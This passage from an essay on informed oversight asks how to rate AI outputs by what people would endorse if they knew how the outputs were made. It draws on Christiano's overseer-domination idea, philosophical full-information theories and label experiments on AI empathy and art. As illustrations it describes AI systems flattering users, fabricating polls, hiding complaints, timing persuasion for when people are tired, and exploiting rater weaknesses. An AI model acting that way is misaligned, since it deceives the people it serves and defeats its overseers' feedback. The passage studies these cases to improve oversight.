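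In their sycophancy example, an assistant praises an argument after the user says they like it. The possible intrinsic reasons are that raters gave better feedback to responses that matched their own views, and that part of the model detects what the user feels and adjusts the assessment to suit. A user who knew both would have a much better idea of what the praise was worth.

They also consider an assistant that jokes about death to someone who, unknown to it, is at a funeral. The joke would normally be funny, and the harm comes from a fact the assistant didn't have, so they count the joke as a mistake, not misalignment. If an evaluator lowered the rating because of the funeral, the rating would reflect the assistant's luck.

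Full informed oversight would cover everything a system does. Shah and colleagues use the term amplified oversight for a nearer aim, which covers one input and one output at a time. Under amplified oversight, a human can give feedback as good as if they understood all of the system's reasons for the output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision. Each condition is weak without the other. For example, a donor who has a charity's accounts but only ten seconds to read them may miss the overheads. No one fully meets either condition, so the definition serves as a target for methods such as debates between AI systems. Shah and colleagues don't know whether informed oversight will work in practice. They think the possibilities range from RLHF being largely sufficient to nobody being able to effectively oversee a system with superhuman abilities.

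Their scenario of a city-planning system shows why a system's own prediction of approval can't replace informing people. The system wants every neighbourhood to have the same layout, so it persuades the planners, fabricates polls in favour and hides the complaints. It believes that the public would agree "if they knew better", and could therefore claim to be acting on informed endorsement. But the people whose approval it predicts never learn that the polls were invented, which is a production fact, or see the complaints, which were omitted, and either might change their minds.

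### Seeing what the system saw

A developer could give the evaluator the entire library, every draft of the novel and a record of each calculation the system performed. The evaluator would then have seen what the system saw, but might still not know that chapter three came from one of the library's books. Christiano later used the example of an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. An overseer who watches the same bits cross the same interface learns almost nothing, because a sequence that looks harmless can cause a lot of trouble. The overseer has to understand what the agent understood about the bits.

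When an output works on people's feelings, an evaluator may see the data the system learned from and still understand little of what it learned. Suppose a model has learned from millions of conversations that a certain rhythm of short sentences makes grieving readers trust whatever comes next. An evaluator could read the same conversations for years without noticing this. Shah and colleagues point out that some of a system's reasons may come from statistical patterns, or from concepts with no short description in ordinary language. They say oversight should account for such reasons even when nobody can make them explicit, though most of the methods they discuss rely on AI systems producing explanations or arguments.

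An evaluator could be cautious and give a low rating to anything it doesn't understand. Christiano objected that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and the system could never take them under this rule. Every action also has some consequences that the evaluator doesn't understand, so the rule wouldn't separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. It would be especially harsh on jokes and songs. Hardly anyone can say exactly why a melody is sad, and people don't usually consider that a fault in the melody.

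In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define an overseer who knows everything the system knows. He had no definition of knowledge, so he compared their beliefs. The overseer's beliefs can be learned by asking. The system might not answer honestly, so he allowed any reasonable way of inferring its beliefs from its behaviour. For example, a chess program's moves may make sense only if it believes that a pawn is worth three tempi, or gained turns. Similarly, a novel-writing system that disguises its sentences most heavily where they follow a published book could be said to believe that it is copying, whatever it says when asked.

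He then asked whose beliefs an onlooker would trust. Write 𝔼 for the onlooker's expectations, *E*_B for the overseer's and *E*_A for the system's. The overseer's beliefs dominate the system's if, for every quantity *X* within fixed limits,

𝔼[*X* | Φ(*E*_B, *E*_A)] = 𝔼[*E*_B[*X*] | Φ(*E*_B, *E*_A)],

where Φ is any suitably simple fact about the two sets of beliefs. In words, whatever the onlooker learns about what the overseer and the system think, she expects the truth to lie where the overseer puts it.

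Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that a poem is copied, and the system's behaviour implies 95%. If an onlooker who hears both figures moves towards 95%, the overseer doesn't dominate the system, because the system appears to know something the overseer has missed. But if the overseer has already found the matching poem and established that both poets were quoting the same folk song, the onlooker would stay at 5%.

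The argument that a better-informed overseer should be enough holds once we assume domination, meaning that an onlooker trusts the overseer's beliefs over the system's. If the overseer scores each output at its own estimate of *U*, and the system chooses one poem over another because it will score higher, then the overseer expects the chosen poem to be more valuable. The onlooker must then expect the same.

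Such an overseer would be hard to build. Christiano considered letting AI assistants share the system's internal weights and activity throughout its training, but thought that none of his practical versions was likely to succeed without additional mechanisms. One difficulty is translating the system's beliefs. He imagined a program that makes its predictions by simulating a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the program could be said to have extensive beliefs about them, but they would all be in the positions of atoms. To match those beliefs, the overseer would have to work out which arrangements of atoms mean, say, that Alice is annoyed with Bob.

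Even an overseer who knew everything in the finished system might miss what happened during training. Training tries a vast number of small changes and keeps those that raise the score. This process may select a phrase that exploits a weakness in the raters, and the finished system may use that phrase without containing anything like a plan to exploit anyone. Christiano acknowledged that a search through many computations might find one that tricks the overseer, so he required the overseer to be better informed than the whole process, including the search. For the GPT-4o update, such an overseer would have to know what the thumbs-up clicks had tended to reward.

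Domination also depends on who the onlooker is. If she knows something the overseer doesn't, she has no reason to defer to the overseer on that point. Christiano accepted that engineers at Google might therefore conclude that their AI serves its users reasonably well, while a user with different beliefs disagrees.

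## What counts as being informed, and whose endorsement counts?

An informed rating is usually hypothetical, because few people who receive an AI-written letter learn how the system wrote it. The standard therefore has to rely on what they would say if they knew. Philosophers have long defined what is good for a person in similar hypothetical terms, and the objections to those definitions are also relevant to scoring AI outputs.

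The simplest theory of this family holds that something is good for you if you want it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives a counterexample: someone may want a strong drug only because they don't know its long-term effects. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the opposite case: someone who would love pineapple but has no desire to try it. Full-information theories deal with both cases by basing a person's good on what they would want if they knew the facts.

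Richard Brandt's version, from *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tests whether a desire survives exposure to the facts. The person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time, a process Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that a desire is irrational if it would not survive this process and rational otherwise. Brandt proposed replacing talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire.

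Peter Railton added an adviser in *Moral Realism* (1986). The adviser to a person, A, is A+, an improved version of A who knows everything about himself and his surroundings and never errs in choosing means to his ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's situation. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that dehydration is making Lonnie ill and that milk would make it worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

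For a fundraising letter, the two versions usually give the same answer. Brandt would ask whether the donor would still approve after learning the facts, and Railton would ask what a donor who knew the facts would want for one who didn't. The answers can differ for a detective story. The system that wrote the story had the murderer's name from the start and withheld it until the last chapter, so the name is an omission in the sense defined earlier. A reader who learns the name on page one may no longer want the book, but could still want their uninformed self to have it with the name left out.

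### Why should the informed verdict count for more?

The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2005 that these theories have no good reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones. Sobel recounts Enoch's comparison with a watch, whose battery is worth charging because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If the reading determined the time, the watch could never be wrong, even with a flat battery. Similarly, if a listener's approval is what makes a pep talk good, it is unclear why anyone should correct that approval with more information. If the correction is an improvement, the talk's quality seems not to depend on the listener's approval.

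Sobel replies that a desire formed in ignorance is, in a sense, a desire for the option as the person falsely imagines it. Correcting the desire means making that picture more accurate, using ordinary facts about what the option is like. He compares this to a careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream. The testers cleanse the person's palate between flavours and vary the order, but they don't need a prior view about which flavour should win.

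This is a good defence of disclosing production facts. The donor who gave 9 to the letter about an invented girl thought she was real, and so was rating a letter the system never wrote. The same argument applies to the letter that left out overheads, provided the donor is judging the requested gift as well as the prose.

### When learning the facts changes the judge

Definitions that rely on "what would happen if" can commit the conditional fallacy, which is to overlook that making the condition true can change the thing under study. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, credits Robert Shope with identifying it in many fields in 1978. Suppose someone's ignorance gives them a reason to visit the library. If they were fully informed, they would not want to look anything up, so a theory that bases their reasons on their informed wishes implies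 that they have no reason to go.

The same mistake would ruin the scoring of explanations. An evaluator who has learned everything the system knew gains nothing from its explanation and might rate it as useless. Railton's adviser avoids this because A+ can want A to have information that A+ doesn't need. The question "Do you approve of having been given this?" also avoids it, because it is about an output that the person received before knowing the facts.

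The adviser's own condition can still distort his advice. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, reports an example from a philosophy class. A's strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes stupider than he was before. A+, the adviser, shares this desire but is far cleverer than A. He would therefore see being in A's place as a terrible decline and would want to die, even though A has not declined at all. One repair, suggested by the philosopher Liz Harman, is to keep the desire tied to A's actual abilities. Another is to have A+ suppose that he is, and always has been, in A's condition, and then say what he wants. In doing so, he may reason from everything he knows except the fact that he knows it.

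Suppose a system writes a birthday verse and an evaluator then reads five better ones it could have sent. The original will now disappoint the evaluator, but the person whose birthday it was never felt that disappointment, so the evaluator should leave it out of the rating. The evaluator can still fairly mark the system down because better verses were available.

Railton conceded that A+ might find it psychologically impossible to set his own desires aside, and that reflecting on a preference tends to alter it. He called for a "perturbation theory" of such effects. For ratings, a developer could estimate part of this effect by giving some evaluators a disclosure of the usual length that contains nothing important. If their ratings still drop by a point, then a one-point drop after a real disclosure is very little evidence that its content mattered.

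Shemmer finds a different gap in Railton's account. A+, the informed version of A, needs some standard for deciding what to want for A, and knowledge and efficiency don't provide one. A+ might want leisure for himself and hard work for A out of spite. Requiring A+ to be benevolent would make the definition circular, since benevolence means promoting A's good, which the theory is meant to define.

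Shemmer considers requiring, at a minimum, that the adviser be able to justify the advice, at least in principle, to someone the person being advised reasonably trusts. In one of his cases, the adviser is a better-informed version of that person who has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. Applied to AI outputs, the requirement would exclude an evaluator who read a system's sources, converted, and now gives low marks to every secular message of condolence. The evaluator is better informed than the bereaved reader, but has no reason the reader would have to accept for marking the message down.

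### The same facts in different words

Brandt wanted people to represent the facts vividly. David Velleman objected in *Brandt's Definition of 'Good'* (1988) that the same facts can be represented in different ways, which can move people differently. If so, there may be no single answer to what someone would want if they were informed.

In the charity example, a donor lowers the silent letter's rating from 8 to 4 after reading that 40 cents of every dollar goes to administration and further fundraising. Suppose the same donor would have lowered it only to 7 after reading that 60 cents of every dollar goes to the charity's work. The honest letter scores 6, so it ranks above the silent letter under the first wording and below it under the second. Asking for a vivid presentation doesn't help, since photographs of the charity's offices and of a family it housed are both vivid.

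According to Sennett, Brandt tried to keep the process neutral by excluding evaluative language, the prestige of the speaker, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. Those exclusions would stop a disclosure from calling the overheads scandalous, but they would permit both sentences about cents. A better remedy here is to show the donor both sentences. They contain the same arithmetic, so a donor who sees them together can notice that the difference in feeling had no basis.

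The effect of the order in which people learn the facts is harder to remove, because nobody can learn the same facts in two orders. Railton hoped that we could build up a large change in belief from small ones whose effects we can predict. This works only if the order of the changes makes no difference in the end, which he admitted was "a big 'if'". Ice-cream testers can vary the order between tasters and average the results. A developer could do the same with donors, though the average might not match any one donor's verdict.

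Sometimes it may be better to leave the result open. A comment on *Against utilitarianism*, a post by the writer Gwern about an earlier paper of Sobel's, suggests that if some informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others another, the lives are incomparable. By that reasoning, if the silent letter scores anywhere from 4 to 7 across fair presentations and the honest letter stays at 6, training should not reward either over the other on this evidence.

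### One judge for every experience

Some facts about an experience may be available only to people who have had it. In papers from 1994 and 1995, Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that one person could take in all such facts and still be a suitable judge. In Sobel's example, the informed self would have to experience every possible first kiss to know what each would be like, but after one, no later kiss could be a first.

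Gwern's outline of Sobel's argument distinguishes two ways a judge could experience all the options. A serial judge lives through them one after another, so the earlier ones affect how the judge experiences the later ones. An amnesiac judge forgets each option before the next, so each is fresh, but may then give conflicting verdicts at different times, and it isn't clear what rule should be used to combine them.

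In Rosati's version of the problem, as Norlin (1995) describes it in a review of her paper, someone is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either life from the inside, you already have to be a certain sort of person. Anyone who could fully appreciate both would have to change so much between them that no stable personality would be left to prefer one.

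This applies to condolence notes on a small scale. The system may have considered twenty drafts, and the nineteen it rejected are omissions. A bereaved evaluator who reads all twenty will read the last differently from the first. Stephen Campbell, whose 2006 thesis Gwern discusses, suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking. Twenty drafts make 190 pairs, so the task would take 190 bereaved readers if each saw only one pair, and the first draft each person read could still affect how they read the second. The ratings would also no longer come from the same evaluator, so the difference between the immediate and informed ratings would no longer isolate the effect of information.

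Informed-endorsement standards should probably not require full information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments don't apply to theories that require only what the person is capable of knowing, and Mark Murphy, whom Gwern quotes, also thought a more modest condition might avoid such objections. In 2009, Sobel himself still considered informed-desire theories the most plausible account of well-being. People routinely make reliable judgements with far less than full information. For example, a donor can tell that a letter about an invented child is worse than one about a real child without reading every possible letter.

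Rosati's other objection is that the adviser may lack authority. To understand how a blunt remark hurts a person's friends, the adviser may need more empathy than the person has, and the person may not care what such an adviser wants. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate but whose imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self wants them to order a chocolate pie. That wish gives them no reason to order it. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, makes a similar point about David, who feels nothing for music now but might become a fan if he knew more about it. Zhuang finds it counterintuitive that going to a music festival would be good for him.

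An evaluator who studies a poem's sources for a week might similarly develop a taste for obscure allusions and mark down a limerick for a retirement card. Railton would answer that the adviser takes account of the actual person's tastes, as Lonnie-Plus does when he considers how unpleasant Lonnie will find clear liquids. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, argues that the adviser's recommendations depend so closely on the actual person's psychology that they can't give reasons unconnected to it. So the evaluator should know more than the recipient but judge by the recipient's tastes, which here include limericks.

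### How someone came to approve

So far, the facts have mattered because they change what people think of an output. Some philosophers of autonomy ask instead how a person came to have an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) lists John Christman's 1991 account among these historical theories. In his later version, the test is whether the person would feel alienated from the attitude if they learned how they acquired it. Being alienated means rejecting the attitude as something they can't accept as their own, which is stronger than wishing it were different.

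Suppose a system persuades someone to support a new bus lane. The argument is sound, its sources are good and it leaves out nothing important. But the system sent it at midnight because earlier conversations showed that this person gives in when tired. The next morning, they check every step and still agree. Someone reviewing only the argument's content would find nothing wrong. Christman's test is whether the person can accept the conviction as their own now that they know about the timing. They might say that they would have been convinced at noon too, or they might feel manipulated.

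A preference can pass the test despite an unflattering origin. Someone who started listening to jazz to impress a classmate may laugh about it thirty years later and still love jazz. The same seems true of outputs, since a system may produce a good joke through an undignified process.

The test shares a weakness with other theories based on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that manipulation or oppression can taint a person's judgements about their own desires as well as the desires themselves. Further reflection doesn't solve the problem, because it can be tainted in the same way. Philosophers have mostly responded by adding conditions to the reflection, for instance that it must be free of distorting influences and have an acceptable history. Someone then has to decide which influences are distorting, and the person's endorsement can't settle that by itself.

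### Choices that any usable standard must make

The formula for the informed rating listed only the output, the production facts and the omissions. The objections bring out several more inputs, so a fuller version would be

*r*(output, *F*, *w*, *t*, *s*),

where *F* is the set of production facts and omissions disclosed, *w* is their wording and order, *t* is the time allowed for reflection, and *s* is the evaluator's state when asked, including whether the output has already affected them. A developer who never thinks about these inputs still sets them, because somebody has to write the disclosure and decide when to collect the rating.

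*F* can't contain everything. The 2007 blog post describes imaginary people who would want to count blades of grass if they learned all the facts about snails. The information causes the desire but gives no reason for it. One commenter suggested, without committing to the reply, that a defender of full-information theories could accept that counting grass would then be good for those people and add that we have little reason to think we are like them. Milder cases seem common. A reader might stop liking a consoling message on learning that the same system was writing a recipe for fish soup at that moment. A reasonable rule is to include a fact if it could give the evaluator a reason, and not just a feeling, to approve or disapprove of the output. Robertson suggests that an adviser may need only the relevant information, and can sometimes recognise that a person is ignorant of something the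 adviser doesn't know either. Similarly, an evaluator who doesn't know the chemistry could judge that a medical summary should have warned of a drug interaction.

Someone has to choose the words for *w*. The charity would probably prefer the sentence about 60 cents, and a rival would prefer the one about 40. If the developer fixes a template and an order before anyone sees the outputs, nobody can tailor the wording to help or hurt a particular letter. The template may still favour one kind of letter, but developers can check for this by trying a second template and seeing which rankings change.

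The right *t* depends on the output. Brandt's instruction to go over the facts repeatedly suits a decision about a donation better than a joke, because jokes usually become less enjoyable with repetition. A donor may need twenty minutes with the accounts, while a minute may be enough to judge a pun. Much longer reflection may also change the evaluator's motives, as Christiano feared it would change Hugh's.

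The choice of *s* is the most awkward. An evaluator asked beforehand is free of the output's influence but has to judge the experience from a description. Sobel imagined a food with a taste so unusual that people are glad to have tried it but never want it again. People can't be sure they will be glad until they have tasted it, and even then the question has to be whether they are glad to have tried it, not whether they want more. That favours asking afterwards about songs and jokes. With arguments, though, an evaluator asked afterwards may approve because the argument has persuaded them.

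Developers could ask for a person's endorsement twice. Before showing the output, they could ask which methods the person would accept, such as invented characters, appeals to guilt or messages timed for when the person is tired. Afterwards, they could ask whether the person endorses the particular output, and score it well only if it passes both tests. People who buy a ticket to a magic show similarly agree to be deceived without knowing how. The first question has to stay general, though, because too much detail would spoil the output's effect.

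### Knowingly wanted flattery and cruel jokes

Even with all these inputs set well, a standard could give a high score to something bad. For example, a novelist might ask an AI system to call every chapter brilliant. She knows it would praise anything, knows that the praise makes her lazy, and has read the honest criticism it could have given her. Her immediate and informed ratings are both 9. Since nothing has fooled her, the flattery meets the standard.

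Brandt's theory would call her desire rational. He accepted that people learn some desires so firmly at an early age that no fact can change them, and that his definition counts these desires as rational. Sennett objects that the definition then counts a compulsive eater's desire as rational even when the eater fully understands the danger. He suggests a third category, non-rational, for desires that the facts don't affect. The same distinction could apply to ratings. If the novelist's rating stays at 9 after she learns the facts, she may have weighed them and approved, or they may have had no effect on her craving for praise.

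One way to tell is to ask about her ideals. Rosati objected that full-information theories tie a person to their current motives and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals can count among their motives. If the novelist wants the praise but would like to be a writer who doesn't need it, the flattery works against something she cares about, and she might rate it lower if the evaluator mentions that ideal when asking. If she has no such ideal, she is much like someone who puts on a virtual reality headset for pleasure, though her novel may still suffer.

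Railton was willing to accept conclusions like this. He wrote that unappetising things might be essential to some people's flourishing, and that it would be wishful thinking to deny it. He preferred to criticise such desires on other grounds, calling cruel ones morally bad and philistine ones aesthetically poor. On this view, the flattery can be good for the novelist and bad for literature, and her endorsement bears only on whether it is good for her.

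The other headings matter more when an output affects someone besides the evaluator. Suppose a man asks for a joke to humiliate a colleague at a party. He knows how the system wrote it, has seen the kinder alternatives and understands exactly how much it will hurt, and knowing all this might raise his rating. The colleague would rate it much lower, but a rule that let her veto the joke would also let a corrupt mayor veto satire about his corruption. Deciding whether the colleague or the mayor has a fair complaint takes a moral judgement about cruelty and public office, which the man's informed approval doesn't supply.

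## Do people change their verdict when told how an output was made?

Psychologists now run experiments that resemble Kant's nightingale story, with an AI system in place of the boy in the thicket. They keep the output the same, vary what they tell people about who made it, and compare the ratings. These are not quite informed ratings. A label such as "written by AI" discloses only one fact about how the output was made, and in most of the studies different people see different labels, so nobody rates an output both before and after learning who made it.

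### Comforting messages

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a complex situation in their own lives. Some received a reply from a stranger, and others received one of similar length from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. The researchers told each person that the reply came from a human or from Bing Chat, and many were told the wrong source.

*실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page on statistics, reanalyses the open data from 455 people. On a seven-point scale of how heard people felt, AI-written replies averaged 5.74 and human-written ones 5.17. The label had the opposite effect, with replies labelled as AI averaging 5.13 and those labelled as human 5.81. The label effect has a Cohen's *d* (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of ratings) of 0.49, which psychologists usually call medium. It was about the same size whether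 an AI or a human had written the reply.

The two effects nearly cancel, so correctly labelled AI replies made people feel about as heard as correctly labelled human replies. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, take this as a sign that people can benefit from comfort they know comes from an AI.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, in which an AI wrote every reply and only the label varied. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. In one study, which found an effect size of 0.34, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply, supposedly from either an AI or another participant. Zhao (2025), in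 *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated this study with a newer model and 272 people and found an effect size of 0.47. Average ratings in the replication were about 8.5 out of ten under the AI label and 9.2 under the human label.

By an informed-endorsement standard, the 8.5 is closer to the right score, because the people who gave 9.2 wrongly believed a human was comforting them. The extra 0.7 is what the system would gain by passing as human. Researchers often call this gap an "AI penalty", which implies that the higher score is the true one.

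### Three readings of a fall in ratings

A rating might fall because the new information corrects a mistake. Suppose a widow receives a condolence note signed by the nurse who looked after her husband, then learns that the hospital's software wrote it and the nurse never saw it. Like the donor who believed in the invented girl, she had based her rating on a false belief. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* gives reasons the source could matter even without a false signature. Sympathy takes a person time and effort, and it builds a relationship that the recipient can rely on later.

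Some of Rubin and colleagues' results support this reading. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that some participants chose to wait for a human to read their story, even though the human wouldn't reply. Bias against AI-written text can't fully explain this, because they weren't choosing between texts. The label also made little difference when the AI's reply focused on understanding the person's emotions, but it mattered when the reply expressed shared feeling or concern. The truth of "I feel for you" depends on who wrote it, whereas a reader can check from the words whether a reply shows an understanding of the situation.

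Ratings might also fall because of prejudice, if people mark down identical text because of its label. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the recipient's attitude can't determine how valuable empathy is. A parent's care is valuable even if the child doesn't recognise it, and therapy can help people who avoid it because they distrust psychologists. Both examples work because the child and the sceptic are mistaken, but someone who thinks a chatbot doesn't care about them may be right. The argument is therefore more convincing for benefits that don't depend on anyone caring, such as clear advice.

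Prejudice is hard to prove even when people are judging advice. In the first study of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated advice that researchers labelled as coming from a human, an AI or both. Participants rated the "human" advice as more empathic than the "AI" advice (*d* = 0.27) and more reliable (*d* = 0.28), but no easier to understand. Advice labelled as coming from both scored no better than advice labelled as coming from an AI alone. The lower reliability ratings aren't necessarily prejudice, even though the label can't make the same advice less reliable, because a patient who can't check medical advice has to judge it partly by its source. Trusting the AI less is a mistake only if its advice is as reliable as the human's.

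Finally, learning the facts may spoil the experience. A magic trick is less fun once the audience knows where the coin went, even if they have nothing against the magician or the method.

A developer should lower the output's score when people change their verdict to correct a mistake, but probably not when they change it out of prejudice. If learning how the output was made spoiled the experience, that suggests the developer asked about enjoyment instead of approval.

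### Crossing the true source with the stated source

Yin and colleagues used a two-by-two design, which pairs each of two true sources with each of two stated ones. Suppose researchers use it to test consoling messages, and ask each recipient how accurately the message described their situation and how cared for it made them feel. These ratings out of ten are invented.

| Who wrote it | Question | Human label | AI label |
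|---|---|---|---|
| A person | How accurate? | 6 | 5 |
| A person | How cared for? | 7 | 4 |
| An AI | How accurate? | 8 | 7 |
| An AI | How cared for? | 7 | 4 |

Under either label, the AI's messages score 2 points higher for accuracy than the other writer's and no higher for care. Because the label is the same in each comparison, these results show the effect of the words alone. Labeling a message as AI-written lowers its score by 1 point for accuracy and 3 points for care, whoever wrote it, which shows the effect of what recipients believe.

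How accurately a message describes a situation doesn't depend on who wrote it, so the 1-point fall in accuracy is probably prejudice. Feeling cared for can reasonably depend on whether anybody cared, so some of the 3-point fall may be a correction. If prejudice takes 1 point off every answer, the remaining 2 points are correction. This estimate is rough, because people may be more prejudiced about feelings than about facts.

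Here the label causes the whole gap in care scores between the correctly labelled AI messages, which scored 4, and the correctly labelled human ones, which scored 7. Without the two falsely labelled groups, researchers might conclude that the AI writes colder messages.

If the AI label lowered the ratings of the AI's messages but not those of the human ones, the label might instead be helping people notice a real fault in the AI's text, such as stock phrases that they had excused when they thought a person had written them.

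To detect a spoiled experience, the study also needs a group that sees no label and a question about approval. If people who see no label give 7 for care and people who see either label give 5, then any mention of authorship spoils the experience. If people enjoy a message less after learning how it was made but are still glad they received it, the disclosure has spoiled their enjoyment without giving them a reason to object.

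The real data resemble the invented table. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the AI label lowered ratings of accuracy by 0.32 points on the seven-point scale, feeling heard by 0.68 and connection to the responder by 0.93. Ratings fell least for accuracy, which depends most on the words, and most for connection, which depends most on who wrote them. This suggests some prejudice and more correction. The label lowered ratings of human-written replies just as much, so there was almost no sign that it exposed faults particular to the AI's text.

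People tend to rate the same words as less accurate when they are labeled as AI-generated. It seems better to tell evaluators about this tendency and let them reconsider than to estimate the prejudice and adjust their scores for it. A developer who adjusted the scores would be deciding which of the evaluators' reasons count, and the scores would no longer be the evaluators' own verdicts.

A label also leaves out most of what an informed evaluator should know. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) labelled every reply truthfully. In all four studies, participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. Wenger and colleagues suggest that people may have answered as if the AI were human, or may not naturally consider that empathy is effortless for an AI. Replies that seemed to take more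 effort made people feel more heard. Participants knew that an AI had written the reply but may have misunderstood how it did so, and a fuller disclosure could have lowered their ratings.

### Paintings and short stories

Art is a useful comparison because viewers of a painting usually haven't confided in anyone and aren't hoping for sympathy. In a meta-analysis of labelling experiments, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, De Rooij (2025) found that knowing AI was involved had a small negative effect on feelings and liking (27 studies) and a moderate negative effect on judgements of meaning (26 studies). The judgements of meaning include judgements of the skill behind a work, according to Dolan (2026) in *Bias against AI art is so deep*. Lower skill ratings could be a correction, since skill is a fact about the maker.

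De Rooij also found a small negative effect on how people perceived basic visual features such as colour and shape. This looks more like prejudice, because a picture is no less colourful if software made it. But the evidence is more limited, since it comes from only six studies.

The bias varied a lot. It was stronger among older people, and stronger in online experiments than in laboratories and galleries. De Rooij told Dolan that many of the experiments presented AI as an autonomous artist, whereas artists typically use it as a material. If so, some viewers were reacting to a misleading account of how artists make such works. *Defending humankind*, which reports four experiments with 1,708 participants, found that people saw the same artwork as less creative and felt less awe when it carried an AI label. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), the effect was especially strong among people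 who believe that only humans can be creative. Telling those people more about one painting may not change their rating much, because a general belief about machines lowers it.

Some experiments find no clear effect. Todasco and Cesare (2026) in *Know Your Author* had 254 people read a story of about 200 words with a human label, an AI label or no author line. The labels had no reliable effect on average ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, or on whether people would recommend the story. With about 85 people per group, though, the experiment would probably miss an effect as small as the ones de Rooij found for liking. In an experiment described by Hedrih (2026) in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, labels also made no difference to how persuasive people found policy messages.

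The way researchers present the works may explain some of the disagreement. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues suggest in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* that results depend on whether people compare works directly. In *Where does the bias begin?*, for example, participants saw pairs of AI-made paintings, one labeled as human-made and the other as AI-made. A label is hard to ignore when the other label is next to it. A developer collecting informed ratings might therefore get larger effects from disclosure by showing evaluators two outputs at once, each with its own disclosure, than by showing them one at a time.

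In a few studies, the same people give a rating twice, which is closer to comparing an immediate rating with an informed one. *Beauty Is Human* cites one in which people rated an image without knowing who made it, then lowered their rating when they learned that an AI had made it. In *Detecting Metadata-Conditioned Response Drift*, 92 people rated four AI-generated images without labels and then with them. Ratings rose for the images that researchers had labelled as human-made. Because that label was false, the second rating was less informed than the first. With only four images, the rise may also have depended partly on which images got which label.

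Another weakness of asking twice is that people who rate the same picture again after learning a fact may guess that the fact is supposed to matter. Telling some people an unimportant fact, as the previous section suggested, would help measure this.

Telling people more about how an output was made could also raise their rating. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* asks whether people would mind AI art less if they watched the AI produce it, or knew how much time and effort it had taken. If so, people told only that a work was "made by AI" rate it lower than they would if they knew more about how it was made.

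### Tricks, endings and sugar pills

When people think less of a comforting message or a work of art after being told how it was made, the reason is usually who made it. They may think less of a magic trick, a surprise ending or a joke because they have learned what makes it work.

Experiments on whether spoilers make stories less enjoyable have had conflicting results. In *Story Spoilers Don't Spoil Stories* (2011), Leavitt and Christenfeld gave people short stories, some with an opening paragraph that revealed the outcome. Readers liked the spoiled versions slightly more, even for mysteries and stories with an ironic twist. In *Spoiler Alert* (2015), however, Johnson and Rosenbaum found that readers enjoyed unspoiled stories more.

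Even if spoilers are harmful, they are a smaller problem for informed ratings than they seem. The experiments revealed the ending before people read the story, but evaluators give an informed rating after reading it. By then they already know who the murderer was, so learning how a system wrote the story won't spoil the surprise.

Magic is a harder case because the audience normally doesn't learn the secret. Revealing the method doesn't always ruin a trick. The magicians Penn and Teller perform the cups-and-balls routine with transparent cups, and audiences enjoy watching how quickly they move the balls. But they are unusually skilled and designed the act around revealing the method, so their success is weak evidence about ordinary tricks.

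Disclosure also makes evaluators harder to reuse. Someone who has learned how a trick works can't give a fresh immediate rating to another trick that uses the same method, and the same is true of jokes built on one template. Training may need thousands of ratings, so a developer who explained every method would keep needing new evaluators.

An evaluator can often learn what matters about how an output was made without learning the secret that makes it work. A magician could say that a coin trick used sleight of hand and that nobody in the audience was in on it. That would answer the objection most people would have without revealing where the coin went. Similarly, a developer could disclose that an AI system's joke used a detail from the listener's private messages, but not explain why the punchline works.

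Some effects persist even after full disclosure. In *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues studied 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome, a painful gut disorder. They gave half the patients pills and told them these were placebos with no active ingredient, like sugar pills. The others received no pills but had similar contact with the staff. After three weeks, 59% of the patients taking placebos reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the others.

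The patients reported their own symptoms and knew which group they were in, so some may have overstated their improvement. The researchers had also told them that placebos can have powerful effects. This was part of an honest disclosure, but it gave patients a reason to expect relief. Telling them only that the placebo had no active ingredient might have worked less well.

Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, compares AI empathy to a placebo. Wenger and colleagues' results suggest the comparison is apt in one respect, because comfort from an AI can work on people who know its source. In their fourth study, participants described situations from their own lives, chose whether a human or an AI should reply to each, and later read truthfully labelled replies. They rated the AI's replies about a quarter of a point more empathic on a seven-point scale. But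 each reply came from the source the participant had chosen for that situation, and people may have saved their harder problems for humans.

### Asking for approval instead of enjoyment

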